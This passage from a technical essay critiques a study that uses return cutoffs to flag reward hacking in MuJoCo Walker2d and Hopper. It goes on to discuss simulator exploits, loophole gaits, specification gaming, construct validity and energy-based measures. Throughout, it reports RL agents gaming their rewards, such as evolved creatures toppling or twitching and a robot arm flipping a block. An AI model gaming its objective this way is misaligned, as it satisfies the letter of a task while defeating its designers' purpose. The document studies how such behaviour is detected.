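E(R) ≥ α,

where E(R) is the expected return and α is the lowest acceptable value. García and Fernández recommend this constraint for someone who already has a reasonably good policy and wants to improve it without letting performance drop too far along the way. They also describe a softer version, in which the return must stay above α with a chosen probability. By either rule, a walker that scores 350 easily satisfies a minimum of 110.

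The survey's upper limits apply to quantities other than the return itself, such as its variance. In one method it covers, a teacher demonstrates the task when the return is below a set value, so a low return is also the sign of trouble there. García and Fernández also warn that α is hard to choose and that constraints on return do not generalize to arbitrary problems.

In an appendix, Singha instead says that the reference policies determined both cutoffs. This is probably where the numbers came from, since they match the reference results so closely. The wrong citation matters because the survey supports using the cutoff as a minimum, while Singha's interpretation of the PPO and SAC results requires a maximum.

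### What does a return of 110 buy?

Singha used version 4 of both tasks. The Farama Foundation documentation for Walker2d-v4 gives the same weights for speed and control as version 5, and the version history lists no change in the size of the healthy reward. The reward per step is therefore 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖². Singha does not say whether the reported returns are discounted, so both cases need checking.

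Suppose first that they are plain sums. Each Walker2d step lasts 0.008 seconds, and the speed terms add up to the total distance, as they do for HalfCheetah:

return = number of steps + 125 × distance in meters − control cost.

The control cost is at most 6 points over a full episode, so a walker that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns between 994 and 1,000 points, about nine times the cutoff of 110. A walker moving at 1 m/s earns about 2 points per step and passes the cutoff after 55 steps (0.44 seconds), when it has traveled 44 centimeters.

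To finish a full episode with a return of 110, a walker would have to move backward at about 0.9 m/s. If the reference policy moved forward at all, its average score of 108.3 means a typical episode ended in less than 0.9 seconds. PPO and SAC, which scored 350, would have lasted less than 3 seconds. On this reading, none of the agents learned to walk. PPO and SAC only stayed up longer or got farther than the reference policy before they fell.

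Now suppose the returns are discounted by 0.99 per step, the factor Singha used in training. Over a full episode, the discount weights add up to almost exactly 100, so a walker at a steady speed v gets

discounted return ≈ 100 × (1 + v).

Standing still earns a return of 100, and the cutoff of 110 corresponds to 0.1 m/s. The reference policy's average corresponds to about 0.08 m/s, or 66 centimeters over the whole episode. A return of 350 corresponds to 2.5 m/s, a slow jog for a person.

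This reading fits the Walker2d results better, because every agent could have stayed upright. But it makes Singha's interpretation much harder to accept. A body that barely moves would be the standard for good walking, and the jogging pace of PPO and SAC would be evidence of exploitation, even though the task rewards forward movement.

A discounted return of 110 does not show that the walker stays up, because one that moves at 1 m/s and falls after 80 steps, or 0.64 seconds, scores close to 110. Discounting also means that later falls barely lower the return. A policy that walks steadily for 4 seconds and then collapses loses less than 1 percent of what it would have earned by finishing the episode.

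Hopper's cutoff is even harder to interpret. A hopper that stands still for a full episode earns about 1,000 points undiscounted or 100 discounted, the same as a walker that stands still. The cutoff of 42 is well below both. Without discounting, a hopper moving at 1 m/s reaches 42 in 21 steps, or 0.17 seconds. With discounting, a hopper that moves forward and scores 42 must have fallen within about half a second. Either way, a hopper that averages 41.1 points is falling over or moving backward, though Singha describes the gait as stable.

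Singha's figures could still come from stable gaits if the reference returns include the joint-acceleration penalty. For example, a policy might walk at 1 m/s for a full episode, earn 2,000 points and lose 1,890 to the penalty, leaving 110. But the benchmark reward that PPO and SAC were optimizing has no such penalty, so the same policy would score 2,000 on it. The cutoff would then compare returns from two different reward functions, and the reference policy would fail it when scored by the benchmark reward.

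The size of the penalty is also unclear, because Singha gives its coefficient, 0.1, but not its formula. Suppose each of Walker2d's six joints swings half a radian either way once per second. If the penalty uses squared acceleration in radians per second squared, it subtracts about 117 points per step, and a policy would do far better by standing still. If it uses the squared change in joint velocity between steps, it subtracts less than 0.01 points per step and would hardly affect the gait. The reference policy could therefore have learned either to walk normally or to stand still.

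### Four Walker2d policies

The four invented policies in the table below show how the cutoff would sort different kinds of movement. The returns for the first three ignore control costs, while the return for the vibrating policy subtracts the maximum control cost. "Intended" means a return of 110 or less.

| Policy | Undiscounted return | Label | Discounted return | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
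| Lurches forward at 0.5 m/s and falls after 72 steps | 108 | intended | 77 | intended |
| Stands still for the full episode | 1,000 | exploiting | 100 | intended |
| Walks at 1 m/s for the full episode | 2,000 | exploiting | 200 | exploiting |
| Vibrates its joints and skids along at 3 m/s | 3,994 | exploiting | 399 | exploiting |

If returns are undiscounted, only the policy that falls over counts as intended, and it scores almost the same as Singha's reference policy. If returns are discounted, the policy that stands still also counts as intended. In both cases, neither the ordinary walk nor the vibration does. Treating 110 as a minimum instead would not separate them either, because both would pass.

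A higher cutoff of 3,000 undiscounted points classifies the walking policy as intended and the vibrating one as exploiting, but only because the vibrating policy is faster. If the walking policy learned to run at 3 m/s with a clean, alternating gait, it would score up to 4,000, slightly more than the vibrating policy, and would also count as exploiting.

This follows from the reward formula for any cutoff. Each meter of progress adds 125 points and the control cost is never more than 6, so the return from a full Walker2d episode determines the distance traveled to within 5 centimeters. Among policies that stay upright, a maximum return therefore just limits average speed. Vibration affects the return only through the speed it produces and the control cost, which lowers the return and so makes a vibrating policy look slightly less exploitative.

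A cutoff on return acts as a speed limit, which is a strange test of intended behavior in a task that rewards speed. A policy that doubles its pace from 1 to 2 m/s without changing its gait raises its discounted return from 200 to 300, so by this test it appears to be hacking more as its walking improves. The test is also circular because the cutoff is set on the same quantity that the algorithms are designed to maximize, so an algorithm that learns well will eventually exceed any cutoff that a competent walker can exceed.

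Under the same test, slow learning looks like good behavior. If a programming error stopped a walker from learning anything, its return would stay low and it would count as intended. UARD's flat curve on Walker2d might also reflect slow learning. The method lowers the value of actions when the agent's estimates disagree, and they are likely to disagree most about movements the agent has rarely tried, including better ways of walking. Singha found that a very strong uncertainty penalty reduced exploration and final returns. On Walker2d, it would be hard to distinguish an agent held back in this way from one that had avoided an exploit without also measuring how it moved.

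### What a reference policy can establish

The best argument for Singha's approach is that the standard came from a separate policy. Singha trained and evaluated that policy independently of UARD, the new method, to avoid a circular evaluation. The acceleration penalty also builds in a definite preference for smooth joint movement, while many benchmark studies include no stated preference about gait.

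However, the reference policy is independent only of UARD. If it was trained on the Walker2d reward plus a penalty, as Singha's description suggests, its gait still depends partly on the reward under examination. The cutoff is also a value of return, which does not measure the property that made the reference policy useful. If smooth joints are the standard, comparing the joint accelerations of PPO, SAC and UARD with those of the reference policy would be more direct. Smoothness measures have problems too, but they can detect vibration.

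The reference policy's score also doesn't establish the maximum score for good walking. Even if the policy walks well and scores 108.3, another good gait might score 350. To justify a maximum, a researcher would need evidence that no acceptable gait can score higher, such as a physical limit on how fast the body can walk. Running 20 seeds of one training procedure shows how consistent that procedure is, but not how well other acceptable gaits might score.

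If the ± figures in Singha's reference results are standard deviations across seeds, the Walker2d cutoff is only 0.4 standard deviations above the reference mean, and the Hopper cutoff only about 0.25. If the scores also follow a normal distribution, a strict cutoff would label about 7 of the 20 Walker2d reference runs and 8 of the 20 Hopper runs as exploiting. Singha could allow some margin above the cutoff, but the paper doesn't specify one.

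In an appendix, Singha reports that policies exceeding the cutoffs were also inspected manually to verify that they moved forward stably, without high-frequency oscillations or unstable postures. Singha does not report the outcome or say whether these were reference runs, PPO and SAC policies, or both. If the policies passed, a return above the cutoff is compatible with good walking, and the PPO and SAC scores are not evidence of exploitation. If they failed, the inspection is much better evidence of exploitation than the return, and readers would need to know what the inspector looked for and how many policies failed.

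### "Solved" thresholds in Gym

Gym and Gymnasium also attach return thresholds to some of these tasks, but use them to judge whether an agent has learned the task. Version 1 of the MuJoCo environments introduced these thresholds, according to the Farama Foundation version history. Farama Foundation's *Register and Make* defines this number as the reward threshold "considered for an agent to have learnt the environment", and the foundation's *Make and register* describes it as the threshold "for completing the environment". An answer on Data Science Stack Exchange quotes older Gym wording, in which a task is "considered solved" when the reward reaches the threshold. The answer's sample code averages the reward over five episodes and checks whether the average meets the threshold.

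Farama Foundation lists a minimum score of 3,800 for Hopper. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation for a package that reimplements the Gymnasium tasks, lists minimums of 4,800 for HalfCheetah and 6,000 for Ant, but none for Walker2d or Humanoid. Under the reward formulas, these scores require speeds of at least 2.8 m/s for Hopper, 4.8 m/s for HalfCheetah and 5 m/s for Ant. The formulas add no standard for posture or footfall, so a HalfCheetah sliding on its back at 6 m/s counts as solving its task.

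The thresholds are also partly conventional. EnvPool gives Hopper a threshold of 6,000, which would require a speed of at least 5 m/s, although its version of the task is supposed to follow Gymnasium's. A threshold based on measurements of good hopping shouldn't differ that much between two packages that simulate the same body.

Gymnasium's Hopper threshold is about 90 times Singha's cutoff of 42. If Singha's returns are discounted, the fair comparison is the discounted return of a hopper moving steadily at 2.8 m/s, which is about 380, or nine times the cutoff. Either way, a hopper that has learned the task by Gymnasium's standard would score far into the range that Singha treats as exploitation. Published undiscounted returns for PPO and SAC on Hopper and Walker2d are also typically in the thousands. By that standard, a Walker2d score of 350 suggests a policy that has learned very little.

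### Return as a minimum standard

A reward hacking study needs a minimum standard of competence. Measures of gait mean little for a body lying on the floor, and a safeguard that stops a walker from exploiting the physics is of little use if it also stops the walker from moving. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition also treats the base policy's performance as a minimum, but for the true reward rather than the benchmark score.

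For Walker2d, a minimum undiscounted return of 1,500 would work reasonably well as a first filter. Staying upright is worth at most 1,000 points, so any policy that reaches 1,500 must cover at least 4 meters. This cutoff would exclude the falling and standing policies in the table and keep the walking and vibrating ones, which a researcher could then compare by how they move. UARD's return of about 110 would fail whether or not it is discounted, because a discounted return of 110 corresponds to roughly 1,100 undiscounted points for a walker at a steady speed.

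Even here, measuring distance and falls directly is more convenient than using return. Gymnasium reports the body's position at every step, so researchers can require 4 meters of progress and 8 seconds without a fall. These requirements are easier to understand than a score of 1,500, and they do not depend on discounting or an added penalty.

An unexpectedly high return can still be a useful warning. If most HalfCheetah policies run at 10 m/s and one reaches 40 m/s, a researcher has good reason to watch the recording and check the physics. The policy might have found a fault in the simulator or a much better gait, and the researcher can't tell which from the return alone.

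## When is a strange gait an exploit, and what evidence could show it?

A researcher who watches the recording still has to classify the movement, and researchers use the word "exploit" for three different things. A simulator exploit is movement that works only because the simulated physics is wrong. A loophole gait obeys the physics and earns the reward, but defeats the designer's evident purpose. An unfamiliar gait does the task well but doesn't look like an animal's. Identifying each one takes different evidence, and some strange gaits are none of these, because the agent learned badly.

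### Simulator exploits

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. His program varied their bodies and controllers together and bred from the creatures with the highest fitness, a score that serves the same purpose as return. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes, reports that some of Sims's swimming creatures reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts.

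The twitching worked because of how the simulator computed motion. It used Euler's method, which treats velocity and force as constant for a short time step, moves everything accordingly, and then recalculates. This is nearly right for slow movement and badly wrong for fast movement. If a part swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, the basic form of the method multiplies its energy at every step by

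1 + (ωΔt)²,

where Δt is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of 0.01 seconds, for example, a part that swings once per second gains 0.4 percent per step, and one that swings ten times per second gains 39 percent. A twitching creature therefore collects energy that its joints never supplied.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed these cells out, and the energy from the pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor.

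A researcher can diagnose these cases by adding up the work done by the joints and the energy released by falling, then comparing the total with the energy of the motion. If the body has more energy than these sources can account for, the simulator's physics is wrong. This test doesn't require knowing how Sims or Cheney wanted a creature to move.

Errors also occur in MuJoCo. AIhub's *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model based reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a carefully tuned learning algorithm that "literally breaks Mujoco". The log contains a warning of an infinite or huge joint acceleration about 40 seconds into the simulation. Such a warning shows that the calculation failed at that moment, but it is much weaker evidence of a failure in the preceding 40 seconds, when the simulated physics may have been sound.

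An energy check can also miss an exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a hide-and-seek experiment in MuJoCo in which the seekers learned to stand on boxes and surf them to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the environment let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were off the ground. The energy came from the agents' own actuators, so an energy check would find nothing wrong. A researcher can find the unrealistic modeling decision by asking what the force pushes against.

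Comparing simulators gives only limited evidence of an exploit. According to *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023), the default HalfCheetah gait in Brax, another physics simulator, pushes off the back knee, while the typical MuJoCo gait uses the feet. This shows that the learned gait depends on the simulator, but not that either simulator is wrong, since pushing off a knee is physically possible and may be easier to learn in Brax.

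### Loopholes and failures to learn

On land, Sims scored creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over. Some added a somersault to travel farther. A rigid tower that topples moves its center sideways by about half its height, so a 20-meter tower would average 1 m/s without taking a step.

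Real towers fall too, so a physics check would reveal no error. The evidence that falling was a loophole concerns the purpose of the task. Sims changed the procedure so that creatures used up the energy of their starting position before scoring began, which is hard to explain if falling was acceptable. Falling also fails as a way to travel, since the same tower would average only 0.1 m/s over 100 seconds.

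HalfCheetahs that move on their backs are harder to classify. In a blog post, Irpan (2018) describes one and guesses how it learned:

1. During random exploration, falling forward earned more than standing still, so the cheetah began to fall forward consistently.
2. From there, one burst of force produced a backflip and a little more reward.
3. Once the cheetah was reliably on its back, pushing itself along in that position was easier to learn than getting up and running.

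Irpan considers this a poor local optimum rather than reward hacking. A poor local optimum is a strategy that small changes cannot improve, although a very different strategy would score higher. Irpan takes "reward hacking" to imply a clever solution that earns more reward than the intended one. In Irpan's view, the reward here already favors running, and the learning algorithm failed to find it.

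If an upright runner outscores the cheetah on its back under the same formula, the algorithm is at fault, but if the upright runner scores lower, the fault is in the formula. Either result is possible with this body. The HalfCheetah in *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) tended to turn upside down as its speed increased, which suggests that overturning can accompany a high score. However, the same pattern could appear if a fast runner tripped and could not recover.

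*Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization* (2020) reports that most Hopper policies trained with PPO learned to jump as far as possible and fall down, and performed relatively poorly. Because this gait lost reward, it was not exploiting the reward. Most of the study's PPO-trained Walker2d policies hopped on the right leg alone, while those trained with the paper's own method stepped with both legs. The one-legged gait does go against a stated purpose, since the Farama Foundation says the second leg is there for walking instead of hopping. Better grip doesn't explain why the policies hopped on the right leg, because the study used version 3 of Walker2d, in which the right foot has less friction than the left.

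Several research groups have treated an upside-down cheetah as a failure, and their reasons are practical:

- The heteroscedastic study gave torso inclination more weight in the reward and ended runs at a tilt of more than 90 degrees, because this helped its controller solve the task.
- *When to Ask for Help* (2022) labels a cheetah's state irreversible once the torso has turned more than 120 degrees, and puts it upright again only if the agent asks for a reset.
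- *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) treats rolling and flipping as undesirable because they could damage a robot.

This is decent evidence that people who use the cheetah want it upright, but it doesn't support a single rule. The limits vary between 90 and 120 degrees, and Irpan's cheetah was making progress in a position that another study calls irreversible.

### The dispute over unfamiliar gaits

The best-known unfamiliar gait comes from DeepMind. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained a humanoid and two simpler bodies to cross obstacle courses. Their video became famous for a humanoid that ran with its arms flailing. The paper does not mention the arms, although it describes some of the humanoid's gaits as "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". Its reward at each step was

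r = min(v_x, v_max) − 0.005(v_x² + v_y²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02.

Here v_x and v_y are forward and sideways speed, y is the distance from the center of the track, u is the set of motor commands, and v_max is a cap on rewarded speed, usually 4 m/s.

Arm movement affects this reward directly only through the ‖u‖² penalty. If six of the humanoid's 21 motors drive the arms and commands run from −1 to 1, using all six at full strength subtracts 0.12 points per step, while running straight ahead at 4 m/s earns about 3.9. Flailing therefore reduces the reward by at most about 3 percent, and it could offset that loss if it helps the body balance.

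One side of the dispute holds that the humanoid did not hack the reward, because the goal was forward progress and it moved forward. Heess and colleagues deliberately chose a simple reward to see which skills would emerge without guidance on how to move. They also found that some differences in gait were unrelated to learning speed or final performance, and took this as a sign of alternative solutions. On this view, if two humanoids cross the same course equally well, calling one gait an exploit because of how the arms move adds a requirement after the fact.

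Others reply that the designers plainly had a gait in mind, because nobody builds a humanoid without some idea of how humans move. Heess and colleagues singled out agents that did well in both performance and "visually pleasing gaits", and they rewarded the planar walker and the quadruped for keeping the torso upright. Irpan wrote of the cheetah on its back that "it definitely isn't what I wanted the robot to do".

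The uprightness terms are weak evidence that the designers wanted the body to stay upright. For the quadruped, the reward is v_x + 0.05n_z − 0.01‖u‖², where n_z is 1 when the torso is upright and −1 when it is upside down. Turning over lowers the reward by 0.1 per step, which an extra 0.1 m/s of speed would offset. The walker's reward has the same penalty for turning over, apart from a separate term for torso height. If these weights expressed real preferences, the designers would hardly care which way up the body was. But Heess and colleagues adapted the formulas from earlier work and did not tune them carefully, so the weights are poor evidence either way.

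The two sides disagree about whether a preference counts as part of the objective when the designer left it out. It should count if the designer would have given up some speed for it, but that is hard to establish afterward. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight bias makes surprising results seem predictable. Similarly, a designer who watches a humanoid flail may feel sure of having always wanted something else. A task description, an ending rule or a list of unacceptable movements is better evidence if it was written before training. By that standard, there is a fairly strong case that an upside-down cheetah is an exploit in the studies that penalize or label it, but only a weak case that flailing arms are.

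The preferred gait also depends on the study rather than the simulated body. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues used 800 human comparisons to train a HalfCheetah to move forward on one leg, and about 900 to train a Hopper to do repeated backflips. On those tasks, an ordinary run or hop would be a failure. In *Habitats* (2026), an evolutionary search over reward programs produced one cheetah that crawls close to the ground and another that jumps on the spot. The experimenters had specified neither objective, so it would be hard to say what gait they intended.

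Dharna and colleagues describe a case that is hard to classify. A research team was searching for gaits that differed in how long each foot touched the ground, and assumed that a contact time near zero was impossible. The team then removed the rule that ended an episode when the humanoid's torso dropped too low. The humanoid fell over and glided forward on its hips, with its hands and torso in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a weakness in the environment and refer to bugs in the simulator's code. But the team had removed the rule on purpose, nothing in the account suggests that the simulated physics was wrong, and the gait had the kind of unusual foot contact the team was searching for.

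### Success for the algorithm, failure of the specification

Much of the dispute arises because people judge the same gait for two purposes. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In its example, a simulated robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block over instead of stacking it.

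Someone developing a learning algorithm can regard this as a success because the agent found a new way to get the reward, but someone who wants stacked blocks has a bad specification. Krakovna and colleagues accept both judgments. A better algorithm can make the specification problem worse, since a weaker one might never find the flaw and might settle on something closer to what the designer wanted.

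The same reasoning applies to the flailing humanoid, which is a good result for the algorithm that trained it. It may also be a failure of the specification, depending on what the humanoid is for. An animator would probably reject the gait, while a researcher who only wants to know whether the algorithm can cross hurdles has no reason to. By contrast, if Irpan's diagnosis of the cheetah is right, that failure came from the algorithm rather than the reward formula.

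A reward hacking study has to judge the specification, but Krakovna and colleagues offer no procedure for doing so. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable, such as the overturned block, to desirable, such as a pivotal Go move that surprised experts. They write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

They also see simulator exploits as specification failures, because the designer wrongly assumed that the physics was sound. That is a reasonable account of causes, but false physics and loopholes require different evidence. A researcher can demonstrate false physics without consulting the designer, but needs some record of the designer's purpose to demonstrate a loophole.

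### Construct validity

Social scientists often measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. They call the thing a construct and the procedure for measuring it an operationalization. Construct validity is the extent to which the procedure captures the construct. *Intended gait* is a construct, and a cutoff on return or a limit on torso angle is an operationalization of it.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this framework to computer systems that make decisions about people. They ask several questions of a measure, including these:

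- Does it capture all the relevant parts of the construct and nothing else? (content validity)
- Does it agree with other measures that researchers have already validated? (convergent validity)
- Does it avoid picking up some different construct? (discriminant validity)
- Does it predict relevant facts that did not go into the measure? (predictive validity)

"Measurement and Fairness" treats validity as a matter of degree, which critical reasoning has to support. It also covers reliability. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness and 96 the next year, though teaching ability rarely changes that fast. A gait measure that varied as much between two runs of the same policy would also be unreliable.

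Agreement between measures can mislead when they share a flaw. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts new arrests in place of new crimes. Jacobs and Wallach expect its scores to agree with those of other programs that count arrests, which would hide the flaw. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that two measures of one trait should agree even when they use different methods. If the measures share a method, their agreement may come from the method instead of the trait. Two exploit detectors that both depend on speed could agree about every HalfCheetah without measuring its gait.

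*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other models' work, but *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation.

Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as a contested construct, one that people understand in conflicting ways, and write that arguments about how to measure it are often arguments about values. The same problem arises with the flailing humanoid. Measuring its arm movement can show that it flails, but not whether the flailing matters. Researchers therefore have to choose first whether the construct they care about is sound physics, a recorded purpose or resemblance to an animal.

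### Five tests of a non-circular criterion

Jacobs and Wallach do not discuss locomotion, but their questions suggest five tests for any criterion that claims to separate intended gaits from exploits:

1. The criterion uses none of the terms in the reward.
2. Its normal range comes from outside the policies under judgment.
3. Nobody used it to train or select those policies.
4. It separates gaits whose status researchers already know.
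5. It has a meaningful value for the body in question.

A criterion that shares terms with the reward will partly measure what the reward already measures. Whether a given measure overlaps with the reward depends on the task. Torso angle is not in Gymnasium's HalfCheetah reward formula, so it can add information there. The DeepMind Control Suite rewards its walker for an upright torso, so a policy that learned that task well will usually pass an uprightness check no matter what its legs are doing.

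Even when a measure is independent, its cutoff can be circular if it is set from the same policies being judged. Suppose a researcher measures joint vibration, which appears in none of the standard formulas, and flags the highest 5 percent of 100 trained policies. The researcher will flag five policies whether all 100 move well or all 100 move by shaking. A range based on animals, physical robots or known motor limits would avoid this problem, if it applies to the simulated body.

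Training on a criterion can make it unreliable as evidence of the intended behavior. Lehman and colleagues describe how this happened when Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping creatures. Krcah first scored the greatest height that each creature's center of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but also some tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold by growing a heavy head on a long pole and toppling headfirst, which swung the foot into the air. Either score would have been a fair measure of jumping in creatures not bred to maximize it. Rules for ending a run early can have a similar effect. If a HalfCheetah run ends whenever the tilt reaches 90 degrees, every policy that completes a run is upright, so being upright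 is no longer evidence of anything else.

The fourth test requires examples that have been classed as exploits or good gaits without using the measure under test. These could include gaits that fail an energy check, or policies trained for a declared purpose, such as Christiano and colleagues' one-legged cheetah. *Do's and Don'ts* used videos of running as desirable examples and videos of rolling or flipping as undesirable ones, for both the cheetah and the quadruped. One of its comparison agents received a reward for running minus a reward for flipping or rolling, and did not learn to run properly. The researchers believe that ordinary forward movement sometimes set off the flipping signal. A flip detector with that fault would fail the fourth test. The examples should also be matched for speed, because a detector that measured only speed would pass if every known exploit were fast and every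 good gait slow.

The final test is whether a measure suits the body it is applied to. Jacobs and Wallach note that standing height may matter less than sitting height for a person who uses a wheelchair. Similarly, a measure that compares left and right legs doesn't suit Hopper, which has only one leg, or HalfCheetah, which has one front leg and one back leg. Even on a suitable body, a measure may not apply to some movements. A humanoid that glides on its hips may never complete a stride, so it has no stride length. The missing value is informative, but researchers should decide in advance whether it counts as a failure.

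The five tests can rule out criteria that would look successful whatever the policies did. A criterion that passes all five is not circular, but it may still measure something the designer doesn't care about, so the tests cannot replace a statement of purpose.

### Applying the tests to a return threshold

The table applies the five tests to Singha's Walker2d cutoff, which treats a return far above 110 as a sign of exploitation.

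| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses none of the reward's terms | Fails | Return is the sum of the rewards |
| Range comes from outside the policies under judgment | Partly passes | A separate reference policy set the level, but it probably trained on much the same reward |
| Not used in training or selection | Fails | PPO and SAC train to maximize return |
| Separates gaits of known status | Fails | A steady walk at 1 m/s and a vibrating skid at 3 m/s both exceed 110 |
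| Meaningful for the body | Partly passes | Every Walker2d run has a return, but a return of 110 corresponds to no particular way of moving |

A limit on joint acceleration would work better, since the reference policy was trained with a penalty on it. The limit would pass the first and third tests for PPO and SAC, whose reward has no such term, and it has a clear meaning for Walker2d's six joints. Its normal range would still come from a single simulated policy, and a researcher would have to check it against fast, sound gaits as well as known exploits before using it as evidence that a walker is vibrating.

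## Does energy use separate natural from exploitative gaits?

Wasted effort is one of the things people object to in a shaking or flailing body, and researchers can measure energy in animals, robots and simulations alike. Energy efficiency was also the objective that Shihab and colleagues' panel chose. The standard measure of it is cost of transport:

COT = E / (Mgd)

Here E is the energy used, M is the body's mass, g is the strength of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and d is the horizontal distance covered. The units cancel, so the result is a plain number. A value of 0.3 means that moving the body 1 meter takes as much energy as lifting it 30 centimeters.

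### Computing it in a simulator

A motor's mechanical power is its torque times the speed at which the joint turns. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, a study of four-legged robots, add up the absolute value of this power over all joints and time steps:

E = Σ |τ × q̇| × Δt

Here τ is torque in newton meters, q̇ is joint speed in radians per second and Δt is the length of the time step.

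Motor work is simple to calculate in HalfCheetah. The Farama Foundation version holds each action for five physics steps of 0.01 seconds, so each motor's torque is constant over that time. The motor's work is then the torque times the change in joint angle, and the policy's observations include the joint angles.

The documentation lists the actions as torques between −1 and 1 newton meters, but the body's model file multiplies each action by a gear value. In a copy of the DeepMind Control Suite's cheetah on Hugging Face, the gears range from 30 at the front foot to 120 at the back thigh, where full effort is therefore 120 newton meters. Treating raw actions as torques would understate the energy by a factor of 30 to 120.

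Researchers also have to decide how to count braking. Suppose a motor does 10 joules of work to swing a leg forward and then absorbs 8 joules to stop it. The signed total is 2 joules, which is right for a motor that recovers all the energy from braking. The positive work is 10 joules, which is right if braking neither uses nor recovers energy. The absolute work is 18 joules, which is right if braking uses as much energy per joule of work as pushing. Muscles fall between the last two cases, because they use energy to brake, but less than they use to push.

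The choice between signed and absolute work matters a great deal for vibration. Suppose a joint has a moment of inertia of 0.1 kg m², the rotor value in the cheetah file, and swings 0.2 radians either way ten times per second. Ignoring the joint's spring, its motor supplies and then absorbs 7.9 joules twice in each cycle. The signed work is zero, so a study that used it could miss the vibration completely. The absolute work averages 316 watts, which adds 0.77 to the cost of transport of the 14 kg cheetah at 3 m/s.

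### Why the control penalty is a different quantity

HalfCheetah's reward already includes a penalty on effort, 0.1‖a‖². Each action is a fraction of the joint's maximum torque, so the penalty depends on torque but not on how fast the joint turns.

When the back thigh motor runs at half strength, or 60 newton meters, the penalty is 0.025 per step whether or not the joint is moving. The motor does no mechanical work if the joint is still, but if the joint turns at 10 radians per second, the motor delivers 600 watts, which adds 0.87 to the cost of transport at a travel speed of 5 m/s.

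Squared torque is a better guide to the heat that an electric motor produces. *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy* (Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to the battery use of a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The formula has a term for mechanical power, a heating term proportional to squared torque, and a constant 42 watts. The benchmark penalty resembles the heating term and omits the other two.

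Even as a measure of heating, the penalty is uneven across joints. A torque of 30 newton meters is the maximum for the front foot and adds 0.1 to the penalty per step, but it is a quarter of the maximum for the back thigh and adds about 0.006. The penalty also accumulates over time, while cost of transport is energy per unit of distance. A HalfCheetah that doubles its speed with the same torques halves its control penalty per meter, but its motors may do as much work per meter as before.

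The benchmark's penalty and the cost of transport both depend on torque, so training gives a HalfCheetah some incentive to save energy. But two policies with the same return and the same total penalty can have very different costs of transport.

### Comparing speeds across bodies of different sizes

A speed of 3 m/s is close to a mouse's limit and an easy trot for a horse, so comparing their energy use at that speed says little about either gait. Biologists usually adjust for size with the Froude number:

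F = v² / (gh)

The Froude number is v²/(gh), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is the height of the hip above the ground. A walker with a stiff leg swings its body over the planted foot in an arc of radius h. Staying on that arc requires an inward force of Mv²/h, where M is body mass. Gravity has to supply this force and can supply at most Mg, so the foot stays on the ground only if the Froude number is at most 1. People usually start running at about 0.5.

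In 1983 the zoologists R. McNeill Alexander and A. S. Jayes proposed that four-legged mammals of different sizes move in dynamically similar ways at equal Froude numbers. Two movements are dynamically similar if multiplying all lengths, times and forces by constant factors turns one into the other. A pony and a large horse at the same Froude number should then use the same gait and keep each foot on the ground for the same fraction of the stride.

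*Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compares the Unitree A1, a small robot, with animals in this way. The robot's values come from the speeds at which it used each gait, and the animals' from the boundaries between gaits.

| Robot or animal | Walking | Trotting | Bouncing, cantering or galloping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 robot | 0.059 | 0.316 | 1.110 |
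| Sheep | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Dogs | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.73 |
| Horses | 0.07 | 0.61 | 1.70 |

The same calculation works for HalfCheetah. In the model file, the distance from the hip to the bottom of the back foot is about 0.62 m with the joints at rest. A policy that earns a return of 10,000 moves at 10 m/s or slightly faster, so its Froude number is about

F = 10² / (9.81 × 0.62) ≈ 16.

A real cheetah, the fastest land animal, can sprint at about 29 m/s. If its hips are 0.75 m high, its Froude number at that speed is about 114. The simulated body's 10 m/s corresponds to 11 m/s for the real animal, which is a moderate gallop. A HalfCheetah that reached 40 m/s would have a Froude number of about 260, more than twice the sprinting cheetah's.

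Walker2d's hips start about 1.05 m above the ground, so by the Froude number limit, stiff-legged walking is impossible above about 3.2 m/s. A return of 5,000 over a full episode requires at least 4 m/s. The documentation describes the task as walking, but any policy with that score must be doing something else, such as running or hopping.

However, the Froude number alone isn't enough to detect an exploit. For a given body, it depends only on speed, so a cheetah galloping at 10 m/s and one sliding on its back at 10 m/s have the same Froude number. It is useful for choosing which animal speed to compare with, but the comparison is rough because dynamic similarity requires bodies of similar shape, and HalfCheetah has a rigid torso and only two legs.

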